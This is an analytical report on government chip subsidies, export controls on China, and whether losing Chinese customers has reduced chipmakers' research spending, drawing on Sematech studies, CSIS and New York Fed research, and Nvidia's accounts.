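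None of these programmes led to the integrated circuit, but Slomovic argues that they still helped, because private engineers learned from them that a large customer was waiting. The Air Force also adapted quickly, keeping its own programme but giving Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop Kilby's idea.

Rivalry between states adds variety only if they choose different technologies. If the United States, Japan and Europe all pay for similar silicon fabs, they add little variety. China is a partial exception, because export controls push its firms towards methods that others have less reason to try.

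### Challengers with a state behind them

In the mid-1970s a senior member of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM and came home believing he had seen a chip that could hold a million bits, far more than any on sale. The news helped persuade Japan's trade ministry to launch the VLSI (very large-scale integration) project, which ran from 1976 to 1980. Five competitors, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, sent researchers to a joint laboratory. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the cost at about ¥70 billion over four years, including ¥29 billion in subsidies. Elsewhere the museum gives a total of ¥110 billion.

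Japanese firms took the lead in memory chips in the 1980s, and the Computer History Museum's *1978* credits this to a follow-on phase of the programme. It is hard to say how much of the success the project caused. Japan's leading chipmakers all took part, so there was no similar Japanese firm outside it to compare them with, and NTT had already run a chip project of its own. Later attempts to repeat the success give some reason to doubt that the project caused much of it. Officials responded to a slump in the 1990s with an "armada" of projects on the same model (Fujimura 2009, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*), but Japan's share of world chip sales fell from about half in the late 1980s to about a tenth by 2019.

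The United States and Japan each copied what they thought had worked for the other. Japan's VLSI project, which became a major trade dispute between them, partly inspired Sematech, an American research consortium. Sematech then influenced the Japanese consortia of the mid-1990s, according to Flamm and Wang in *SEMATECH Revisited*.

Taiwan is a stronger example of a state-backed challenger that changed the industry. Its government built a pilot plant in the 1970s with technology from the American firm RCA, and TSMC grew out of that work in 1987. As a foundry, TSMC made chips for other companies, so designers such as Nvidia didn't need their own factories. Goldberg and colleagues think such designers might not have flourished without the early subsidies.

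But Taiwan had help from abroad. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. South Korea's three chipmaking conglomerates formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. Taiwan and South Korea were Cold War allies of the United States, and American firms were willing to share what they knew. Chinese challengers now face controls meant to stop such transfers. These precedents are therefore much stronger evidence that rivalry between friendly countries speeds progress than that rivalry between hostile ones does.

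### Sematech and the research that firms neglect

Firms have good reason to neglect some kinds of research. If a chipmaker pays to improve a manufacturing machine, the machine's maker will usually sell the better version to the chipmaker's rivals too. Public money can fund the research that firms neglect.

Losing ground to Japanese competitors was part of the reason 14 American chipmakers formed Sematech, a research consortium, in 1987. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Members paid most of the rest and sent about 220 of their technical staff to work at a shared site in Texas. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that all the member executives it interviewed said they had gained useful technology or know-how from Sematech (GAO 1991). Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed the resulting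 improvements in production had saved it $200 million to $300 million.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used company accounts to compare the research spending of six Sematech members with that of other firms. Their sample covered 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, and they allowed for each firm's age, its usual spending and conditions in each year. Members' research spending fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points relative to sales, which Irwin and Klenow calculated was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. It would have been expected to rise if Sematech had led firms to do more of the research they usually neglect.

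One reading is that the subsidy crowded out private research, so the public paid for work firms would have done anyway. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* presented the study as evidence that Sematech had not produced the kind of research its backers intended.

Irwin and Klenow preferred another explanation, that members had stopped duplicating each other's work. Suppose 14 firms each plan to spend $10 million testing the same machine. If Sematech tests it once for $10 million and shares the results, total spending falls by $130 million and the firms learn just as much. The $300 million fall in members' spending fits this explanation better. If public money had simply replaced private money, their spending would have fallen by only about $100 million, the size of the subsidy.

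This reading adds little to the case for subsidies. Firms that save money by sharing research have a reason to do it without public help. When the subsidy ended in 1996, Sematech's members continued their joint research and paid more than before. However, they might not have started without the government.

The estimate is unreliable. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious errors in the published results. In one version, a reported fall of about one percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point. The sample also included 12 firms that did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates were still very imprecise. They concluded, with reservations, that Sematech had reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

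They also showed how sharing could increase research. Two firms might each need the same preliminary work before starting a project of their own. If neither can afford it alone, splitting the cost could make both projects worthwhile. We therefore can't tell from a change in total spending whether chips improved faster. Irwin and Klenow also looked at members' productivity, but it varied too much from year to year for them to detect any effect.

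### What governments fund now

Today's programmes are much larger. The CHIPS and Science Act provides roughly a hundred times as much a year as Sematech's subsidy, before adjusting for inflation. The table shows the main programmes. Most of the figures up to 2022 come from Goldberg and colleagues, and the later ones are totals that governments announced.

| Place | Programme | Amount | Research or factories |
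| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $52.7 billion, plus a tax credit for factories | $39 billion for factories, about $13 billion for research and training |
| China | National chip fund, from 2014 | $47 billion | Stakes in companies, mostly manufacturers |
| China | Third phase of the fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | Stakes in companies |
| Japan | Three packages, 2020–21 | $3.5 billion to $6 billion each | Mostly factories |
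| Japan | Chip and AI plan to 2030, announced in 2024 | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) | Both |
| South Korea | Korean New Deal, 2021 | $72 billion | Both, along with other industries |
| South Korea | Chip support package, 2025 | 33 trillion won (about $23 billion) | Mostly loans to companies |
| European Union | European Chips Act, 2023 | €43 billion, public and private | €3.3 billion of EU money for research and pilot production |
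| India | Chip and display programme, 2021 | $10 billion | Mostly factories |

These totals are not strictly comparable, because a loan costs a government less than a grant of the same size and some packages cover more than chips. The American programme has also changed. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for factories from 25% to 35%. The following month the government converted $8.9 billion in support for Intel into a stake of about 10%. The Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit chosen to run the main research centre.

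China's national fund is only a small part of its effort. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that between 2010 and 2022 China committed $42 to chips for every $1,000 of its average annual output. That implies a total of about $500 billion, most of it presumably from provincial governments. They conclude that China's spending is not unusual for the size of its economy, because South Korea committed $51 per $1,000. But nearly all of the Korean figure comes from the Korean New Deal, which covered much besides chips. The absolute amount matters more for the pace of progress worldwide, and China's is by far the largest.

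The CHIPS Act would add little to what firms already spend on research. It provides about $11 billion for research over five years, or $2.2 billion a year, which is 2.4% of the $90 billion the industry spent in 2019. If the growth rate of performance per dollar is proportional to research spending, the rate would rise from 49% to about 50% a year. After ten years of such funding, buyers would have the performance per dollar they would otherwise have had three months later. The gain would be larger if officials chose valuable work that firms neglect, and smaller if firms cut their own research in response.

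### Learning in subsidised factories

The main objection to this argument is that most of the money buys capacity, and new factories can make chips more plentiful without making them better. Goldberg and colleagues examined 58 government policies for the chip industry from 2010 to 2022 and found that 34 supported production and 30 supported research, with some doing both. Support for production increased after 2020. In 2019, the OECD had found that most of the direct government support it could identify was for research. Too many factories can also leave the industry short of profits. Japan's trade ministry, METI, has said that China's industrial spending could lead to excess capacity in several industries.

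Supporters of factory subsidies reply that chipmakers learn by producing. A subsidy lowers costs for a foundry, which can then charge less and sell more. The extra production gives the foundry experience, which lowers its costs again. Some of the benefit reaches newer chips. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that when a foundry makes a wafer with one technology, it gains 18% as much experience in each of its other technologies.

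The direct effect of past subsidies looks small. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much cheaper production was in other countries than in Taiwan between 2004 and 2019, after allowing for wages, quality and experience. They attribute the difference of 4% to 7% to subsidies, although it would also include the effect of anything else they left out. If manufacturing makes up a quarter of a chip's price, even a 7% saving on manufacturing would put buyers only about two weeks ahead of where they would otherwise be.

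Subsidies could do more if several countries used them at once. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a subsidy race could become a "race to the top" if it increased world production, weakened dominant firms and let countries learn from each other. They have not yet simulated such a race, but their estimates can be used to work out roughly how much extra production would be needed to keep countries learning as fast as a single producer. Suppose two countries split production that one used to do alone, and each learns a seventh as much from the other's output as from its own, in line with those estimates. Their combined output would have to be 75% higher for each to have as much experience as the single producer would have had.

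This argument assumes that knowledge still passes between the two countries. If they learned nothing from each other, their combined output would have to double to bring costs as low as a single producer would have.

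## The argument that politics changes who gets chips, not how fast they improve

Both arguments so far assume that governments can move enough money to change how much research chipmakers do. A third argument is that private demand for AI is now so large that it alone determines how fast the best chips improve. Buyers pay high prices for these chips, the profits fund the next generation, and a chipmaker that falls behind loses orders worth billions of dollars. Governments can still decide which countries may buy the chips and influence where firms build factories. But on this view, engineers would have designed much the same chips at much the same time without these policies.

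### Private spending and public subsidies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent over $210 billion, about four times the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act.

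The world's main public chip programmes total roughly $380 billion, but governments committed that money over more than a decade and will not finish paying it out before 2030. The four companies plan to spend almost twice as much in a single year. Between January and October, they raised their plans for 2026 by roughly $80 billion, an increase larger than the CHIPS Act.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses. It also pays for finished chips, while subsidies pay for factories and research. Comparing the research that each kind of money supports is fairer. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. If the sellers had put 17.7% of that into research, the average for American chip firms in 2024, they would have spent about $35 billion. The CHIPS Act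 provides about $2.2 billion a year for research. Firms rarely increase research as fast as their sales grow in a boom, so $35 billion is probably too high, but even a third of it would be about five times the CHIPS Act's research funding.

Demand also attracts competitors. In 2017 Nvidia's best data-centre chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that by 2025 AMD's best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's. Nvidia still kept most of the market, partly because its software is better. Shipments of Google's chips are growing quickly too. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

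### Sharing out a limited supply

When factories sell everything they can make, a government that blocks one buyer mostly helps another. This was roughly the situation in early 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its 3 nm production was three times what it could supply. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their whole output for 2026, and some customers were reportedly offering double the usual price for chip production.

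Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, then stopped in March while it waited for the Chinese government to approve imports. It reportedly moved the production capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which already had more orders than Nvidia could fill. China's delay changed who would get chips from those production lines, but it probably cost Nvidia little revenue.

Politics can still affect the total amount of computing power produced. An H200 uses six memory stacks, and the more advanced B200 uses eight of the same kind. If memory is the bottleneck, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200, so IFP calculated that American buyers lose 1.7 H200s' worth of computing power for every H200 made for China. Since China gains one H200, the world's total falls by 0.7 of an H200.

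This effect is small compared with the whole market. IFP estimated that American rules would allow China up to a million H200s. If Nvidia had to make all of them, the world would lose computing power equal to 700,000 H200s, or about a third of the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped in one quarter. The real loss would be smaller, because Nvidia already had hundreds of thousands of H200s in stock.

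Politics has clearly affected who gets the chips, though it is hard to say how much. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. But American companies would have bought a large share anyway because they have the most money to spend. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chips end up wherever they earn the most, so a ban works like a tax. After readers objected, the author conceded that export controls probably do matter. One reader noted that Russia still sells its oil under sanctions, but for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the usual price.

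Smuggling figures support both sides of that exchange. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, but only 3% of the world's stock.

### Why growth in sales slowed after 2023

Computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. The timing makes politics a plausible suspect, because in October 2023 the United States banned the A800 and H800, Nvidia's versions for China. The sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* make it possible to check. This table gives Nvidia's sales in thousands of "H100 equivalents", which count each chip according to its computing power relative to an H100:

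| Quarter | Versions for China | Other Nvidia AI chips | Chinese versions' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 | 17 | 75 | 18% |
| Q2 2023 | 41 | 171 | 19% |
| Q3 2023 | 66 | 277 | 19% |
| Q4 2023 | 23 | 427 | 5% |
| Q1 2024 | 21 | 551 | 4% |
| Q2 2024 | 33 | 649 | 5% |
| Q3 2024 | 41 | 791 | 5% |

In the quarter of the ban, sales of the chips Nvidia made for China fell by two-thirds, a loss of 43,000 H100 equivalents, while sales of its other chips rose by 150,000. The H800 was basically an H100 with slower links, so Nvidia could easily make H100s for other customers instead.

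The ban does not explain the slowdown in Nvidia's sales growth. Total sales grew 6.2-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, but only 2.4-fold from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. Without the versions made for China, growth fell about as steeply, from 7.3-fold to 2.9-fold.

The end of an unusual surge is a better explanation. Epoch AI links the growth in 2023 to the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100. Sales were also small enough at first that chipmakers could expand quickly by using capacity that had served other products. That capacity is running out. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, expected AI to take about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. After that, growth has to come mainly from new factories and better chips.

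*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same 2.5-fold annual growth in the performance of the most powerful AI computing clusters, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin to appear in the data.

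Whether performance per chip grew more slowly after the October 2022 export controls depends on the measure. On total processing performance, the score used in American export rules, Nvidia's best chip improved by about 51% a year from the V100 (2017) to the H100 (2022), and by 52% a year from the H100 to the B300 (2025). On 16-bit arithmetic, annual growth fell from 51% to about 31% over the same periods. Much of this difference is probably because Nvidia added circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which raise the first score but not the second.

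None of this is strong evidence that the controls had no effect. There are only a few generations to compare, and progress between them was uneven even before the controls. Nvidia probably also began designing the B300's generation before October 2022, so any cut in research would mostly show up in later chips.

### The gap between the best chips and the chips China may buy

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how far export controls hold a restricted country back. They took the Nvidia data-centre chip with the highest total processing performance in each year, then found the best one that each version of the rules would have allowed Nvidia to export. They calculated the gap by dividing the first chip's score by the second's.

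The October 2022 rule allowed powerful chips, such as the H800, as long as their links to other chips were slow. Later rules limited processing performance itself, which left the H20 as the best chip China could buy. The B300 scores about 56,000 on that measure, 23.6 times the H20's score of about 2,370. Once China could buy the H200, which scores about 15,800, the gap fell to 3.5 times. The gap would have been the same under the original rule, because the H800 and the H200 have nearly the same peak performance.

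The gap in performance per dollar was smaller and fell from 5.2 times to 2.6 times, so a Chinese buyer could get twice as much computing power for the same money as before.

These ratios compare only Nvidia chips that China could import legally. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 77% of the computing power of an H100, according to estimates in Epoch AI's sales data. A Chinese company that could get one faced a gap of about 4.6 times with the B300, even when the best Nvidia chip it could buy was the H20. But the 910C was hard to get in large numbers, because Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was only about 5% of Nvidia's. Even so, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after the United States tightened controls on the H20.

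Later rules left the 3.5 figure unchanged, but the November 2026 limits on remote access mattered in practice because a Chinese company renting Blackwell chips abroad had previously had no gap in the chips it used. Many Chinese buyers also cannot yet get the H200s that American rules allow, because China has been slow to approve imports.

The gap will grow if the H200 remains the limit while Nvidia's best chips keep improving. If those chips improve by 52% a year, the gap would return to 23.6 times in about four and a half years.

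A rule change can move this gap even when the best chips stay the same. The H200 decision cut the gap by 85% without any change to the B300. If Nvidia had made the B300 half as fast, the gap would have been only 1.8 times, which would look like good news for China even though the world had worse chips.

### Losses that a boom could hide

Politics may have done harm even though sales rose, since they might have risen faster without it. When Nvidia loses a customer during a shortage, it can use the factory capacity for another product, but it cannot repurpose finished chips that other customers no longer want. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. At $27,000 each, the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, the unsold chips were worth about $19 billion. IFP found weak public evidence that American customers wanted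 them at that price.

Lost demand could also slow investment. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion, or more than a quarter of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2025. Some of those orders may have been inflated, because buyers often order more than they need during a shortage. But if TSMC and the memory makers could have counted on even half of that demand every year, they might have built more factories. Those factories would mainly have increased the supply of chips in later years. The chips themselves would have been better only if the extra profits had also paid for more research.

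### What happens if demand weakens

If demand sets the pace of progress, that pace depends on the spending boom continuing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that fears about such spending had contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares.

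In November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI accelerators in 2030 by 40%, to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*. The firm cited slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing. That is still several times what buyers spent in 2025, but spending would rise only about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030. Supply could catch up with demand at that pace. If it did, a chipmaker shut out of China would have fewer other customers waiting, and the lost sales would be more likely to reduce its research budget.

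Supporters of the demand view can reply that such a slowdown would confirm that demand matters most. The cut to the 2030 forecast is about $615 billion, eight times the $77 billion that American firms earned from chip sales in China in 2024. That is a good reason to expect markets to matter more than trade policy, but the policy would still do harm because research would suffer from both losses at once.

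### Dependence on a few partners

The demand view also assumes that the firms behind the best chips can keep working together. TSMC has nearly 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, and its 3 nm and 4 nm processes share 85–90% of their tools. A political dispute that stopped TSMC from getting some of those tools, or the parts to maintain them, could disrupt several generations of chips at once.

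Governments have mostly avoided this so far. The Dutch government keeps EUV machines out of China but lets ASML sell them to TSMC, and the American tariff on advanced chips exempts those for use in the United States. China also has reason to be cautious. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The demand view therefore reasonably describes politics that redirects sales but leaves these partnerships intact. It would fail if the partnerships broke down, because money could not quickly replace them. Even with TSMC working normally, customers offering double the usual price could not get all the chips they wanted.

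## Has losing Chinese customers cut chipmakers' research?

The case that fragmentation slows progress depends on chipmakers cutting research when they lose Chinese customers. In ITIF's model, research spending falls in proportion to lost sales. Company accounts now cover more than seven years since the Huawei listing and four since the October 2022 controls. They show that research spending has risen steeply at the firms with the most to lose. But the AI boom would have raised it anyway, and it might have risen further if the Chinese market had stayed open.

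### Research spending at thirty chip companies

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked for a fall in research. Andreas Schumacher, then a visiting fellow there, studied the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock market index of chip firms, in September 2024. Schumacher read transcripts of their earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, to find out which companies the controls had affected. One group was affected by the Huawei listing in May 2019 and another by the October 2022 controls, with two companies in both groups. The companies affected by neither served as a comparison.

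Schumacher then compared each group's research spending and patent filings in the two years before each measure with those in the two years after. Every company counted equally, so the largest could not dominate the averages.

| Measure | What changed | Affected companies | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Research spending | up about 30% | up about 30% |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Patent filings | up 21% | up 12% |
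| Controls of October 2022 | Research spending | up 68% | up 27% |

There are no patent figures for the second period because filings stay secret for 18 months. Filings from the full two years after October 2022 have been public since about April 2026, so someone could now compile the figures.

Schumacher found no manager who said the Huawei listing had reduced innovation, and managers sounded just as confident after 2022. This is weak evidence, because managers on these calls want to reassure investors. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites similar evidence from a text analysis, in which firms subject to export controls talked more about domestic investment and research.

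The 68% figure can't isolate the effect of the controls, so it is weaker evidence against fears of fragmentation than it looks. The 2022 rules covered chips for AI data centres and the tools for making them, so the affected companies were largely the ones selling into the AI boom. Suppose the controls cut those companies' research by 10%. Without the controls, their research would have grown by 87% instead of 68%. That would be a serious loss, even though the affected companies still far outpaced the others.

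The way Schumacher chose and sorted the companies could also hide harm. A firm that lost Chinese sales but never discussed them would be in the comparison group. A firm that the controls badly damaged might have dropped out of the index before September 2024. And because every company counts equally, one company in a group of ten that tripled its research would raise the average by 20 percentage points.

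The 2019 comparison is more informative, because the Huawei listing did not single out companies that were about to boom. Research grew equally fast in both groups, which suggests that losing Huawei did little damage. But a comparison of so few companies could easily miss a small effect. For example, if Huawei had bought 5% of the affected companies' output, and losing it had cut their research by the same proportion, that research would have grown by about 24% instead of 30%.

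Schumacher offers four possible explanations for the results:

- The companies affected in 2022 were selling into a market that grew much faster than the rest of the industry.
- Governments were promising subsidies at the same time, which reassured companies that public support would continue.
- Chipmakers kept their most demanding customers and suppliers. American AI companies still bought the best chips, and TSMC still bought the best tools.
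- The leading firms had large market shares and high profits, which would have cushioned their research budgets against lost sales.

The first of these best explains the gap between the two groups. Subsidies probably explain little of it, since most of the money was for factories, which companies such as Nvidia don't own. The last two help explain why research did not fall in either group, but both depend on conditions that could change. Schumacher warns against treating the findings as a reason to expand controls indiscriminately.

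### Suppliers that lost a listed customer

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reached a much less reassuring result in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed paper revised in 2025. They collected the names of 732 Chinese companies and institutions that the United States had put on the Entity List or two similar lists, then matched the names to a database of suppliers and customers to find the American firms that had been selling to them.

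They compared each affected supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had not lost a customer in this way. The comparison ran from three years before each listing to three years after. Before the listings, the two groups lost and gained Chinese customers at similar rates, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the later differences.

Share prices reacted within days. Over the 20 days after a listing, the average affected supplier's shares fell 2.5% relative to what wider market movements would predict. That is a loss of $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156 affected suppliers with share price data. The suppliers' accounts then deteriorated compared with those of similar firms:

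- Revenue fell by 8.6%.
- Operating profit fell by about a quarter.
- Employment fell by 6.6%.
- Banks cut their term loans to these firms, charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods.
- Capital spending did not fall significantly.

The suppliers also lost more Chinese business than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that those customers would pass goods on to listed firms. They also formed fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues report a fall of 60% to 68%, but this seems to be an arithmetical error, because their estimates imply a fall of about 40%. The suppliers did not find replacements elsewhere. After three years, they had about 13% fewer customers in total, and the number of American customers had not changed significantly.

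The listed Chinese firms adjusted more easily. They formed roughly 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar firms, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from foreign companies they already dealt with. Revenue at their suppliers in countries allied with the United States rose by about 14% to 17% relative to similar firms. This supports the assumption in ITIF's model that foreign companies pick up sales that American ones lose.

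### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. The closest thing they measured was capital spending, and they take its stability as a sign that the controls left firms' long-term investment opportunities largely intact. Research is also a long-term investment, so firms may have protected it in the same way. But research budgets consist largely of salaries, and these firms employed fewer people. The study doesn't show whether they employed fewer engineers.

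In Schumacher's data, research spending at the companies affected by the Huawei listing grew by about 30%, the same as at other companies. If the affected companies had lost 8.6% of their revenue and cut research spending in proportion, it would have grown by about 19%. The two samples differ and the groups are small, so this comparison is only suggestive, but both it and the steep fall in operating profit fit the explanation that firms kept spending on research and accepted lower profits.

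CSIS's *Collateral Damage* draws a stronger conclusion from the New York Fed's results, arguing that the controls may undercut America's own innovation agenda. That may be true, but it depends on lost profits leading to less research, which Crosignani and colleagues did not test.

Timing probably matters even more than the choice of measure. The company accounts in the New York Fed study end in 2022, so almost all of them predate the October 2022 controls and the release of ChatGPT. They cover an ordinary market, where a supplier that loses a large customer can't easily find another. Schumacher's second comparison covers a boom in which AI companies were competing for chips. Losing China can be expensive in an ordinary market but cost little during a boom, so relying on evidence from the boom means assuming that it will last.

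The New York Fed sample also includes many firms outside the chip industry, such as makers of industrial machinery. Half of the affected suppliers had less than about $2 billion in assets, so many were far smaller than Nvidia or Applied Materials. A small supplier with one important Chinese customer has less profit to absorb the loss, and banks may be less willing to lend to it.

### Why toolmakers sold more to China

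Sales to China boomed for the companies that make chipmaking tools, even though American, Japanese and Dutch export restrictions should have left them among the most exposed. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, collected figures from the six largest toolmakers for CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. At the three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Advantest also grew faster in China than elsewhere.

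Allen thinks Chinese chipmakers most likely bought equipment early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said Chinese buyers would probably cut their purchases soon, because they were struggling to "digest" the equipment they already had. A Lam executive described similar stockpiling the following month.

Early buying makes export controls look harmless for a while. For example, a Chinese chipmaker might plan to buy 100 machines a year for five years, then hear that a ban may be coming. It buys 150 a year for three years and 25 a year for the last two. The total is still 500, but sales fall by five-sixths in the fourth year. An economist who looked only at the first three years would see sales 50% above plan and might conclude that the threat of controls had helped the toolmaker.

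The toolmaker can keep up its research through such a swing if it saves some of the money from the early surge. It is more likely to cut research if it mistakes the surge for lasting growth and hires accordingly. The large drop that executives were expecting in 2024 had not appeared in trade figures by 2025, when China's imports of chipmaking tools were still well above their 2022 level.

The controls also led Chinese chipmakers to buy fewer advanced tools and more of the older kinds still allowed, while advanced tools went to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from worldwide demand for wafers, whichever country makes them. On that view, export controls shift demand for advanced tools between countries without reducing it, so toolmakers still have a reason to develop better ones.

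American toolmakers also shipped more of their Chinese orders from factories outside the United States, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen found that their sales to China were 1.1 times American exports of such tools to China in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. The shift helps explain why those exports fell so sharply while the companies' revenue in China grew. It may have hurt American workers, but the companies could still spend the revenue on research.

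Allen estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied only about a tenth of the equipment bought in China in 2023, so foreign toolmakers held most of that market and could still lose it.

By late 2026 demand for AI chips was lifting toolmakers' sales strongly, and Applied Materials appeared to have enough money for research. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 53% in its latest quarter, to $10.41 billion, and that sales of its chipmaking systems rose 64%. Revenue for the full financial year grew 21% to $34.45 billion, according to Kwon (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. The company returned $4.75 billion to shareholders, more than half the cash from its operations. It also opened a joint research centre in Silicon Valley and signed up new partners, including Intel and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia.

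### Nvidia with and without China

Nvidia's accounts are the clearest record of a company losing much of its Chinese business. The revenue figures below come from its annual filing, as reproduced by edgar.tools. Nvidia's financial years end in January.

| Financial year | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
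| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion | 14.2% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion | 9.9% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion | 8.6% |

In the 2026 financial year, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by 21% and its research spending rose by 43%. The revenue figure covers all of Nvidia's products and classifies sales by where the customer has its headquarters, so it is a poor measure of AI chip sales inside China. For example, a chip that a Chinese company installs in Malaysia counts as Chinese revenue.

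Nvidia's sales of the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, nearly vanished in 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April, when the United States began to require a licence to export the chip to China. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge was larger than the $4.0 billion it spent on research that quarter. By the quarter that ended in October, H20 sales had fallen to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

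Nvidia did not cut research after the loss. A year after the charge, its quarterly research spending had risen 58% to $6.3 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia had lowered its top revenue target for executive pay from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the H20 controls. The $30 billion reduction roughly indicates how much business the company thought it might lose. Its revenue ultimately exceeded the original target by $26 billion.

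Nvidia has since stopped counting on AI chip sales in China. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, which assumes none from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia might still have spent more on research if it could have sold freely in China. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 financial years, Nvidia's research spending rose by about 6 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, much less than the 17.7 cents in ITIF's model. At that rate, another $50 billion of sales would raise its research spending by about $3.2 billion a year, an eighth of what it was spending in early 2026.

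The loss is probably much smaller. To lose that much, Nvidia would have had to win the whole Chinese market without diverting chips from customers elsewhere, who were buying everything it could make. Money isn't limiting Nvidia's research either, so it won't have to abandon a promising chip because it can't pay the engineers. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than it spent on research in the whole 2026 financial year. In the previous two quarters, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $42.4 billion on shares in other companies.

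A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers might abandon projects that made sense only with them. For Nvidia, the obvious examples are weakened chips like the H20. Dropping such work would reduce Nvidia's research spending but would hardly slow progress at the frontier, and it might free engineers to work on better chips.

### What would reveal harm

A fall in AI demand while China remained closed would be a much harder test. Nvidia's profits would protect it for some time. If its revenue halved from the October 2026 level and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) fell from 75% to 50%, it would still earn about $29 billion a quarter before operating expenses. Those expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion.

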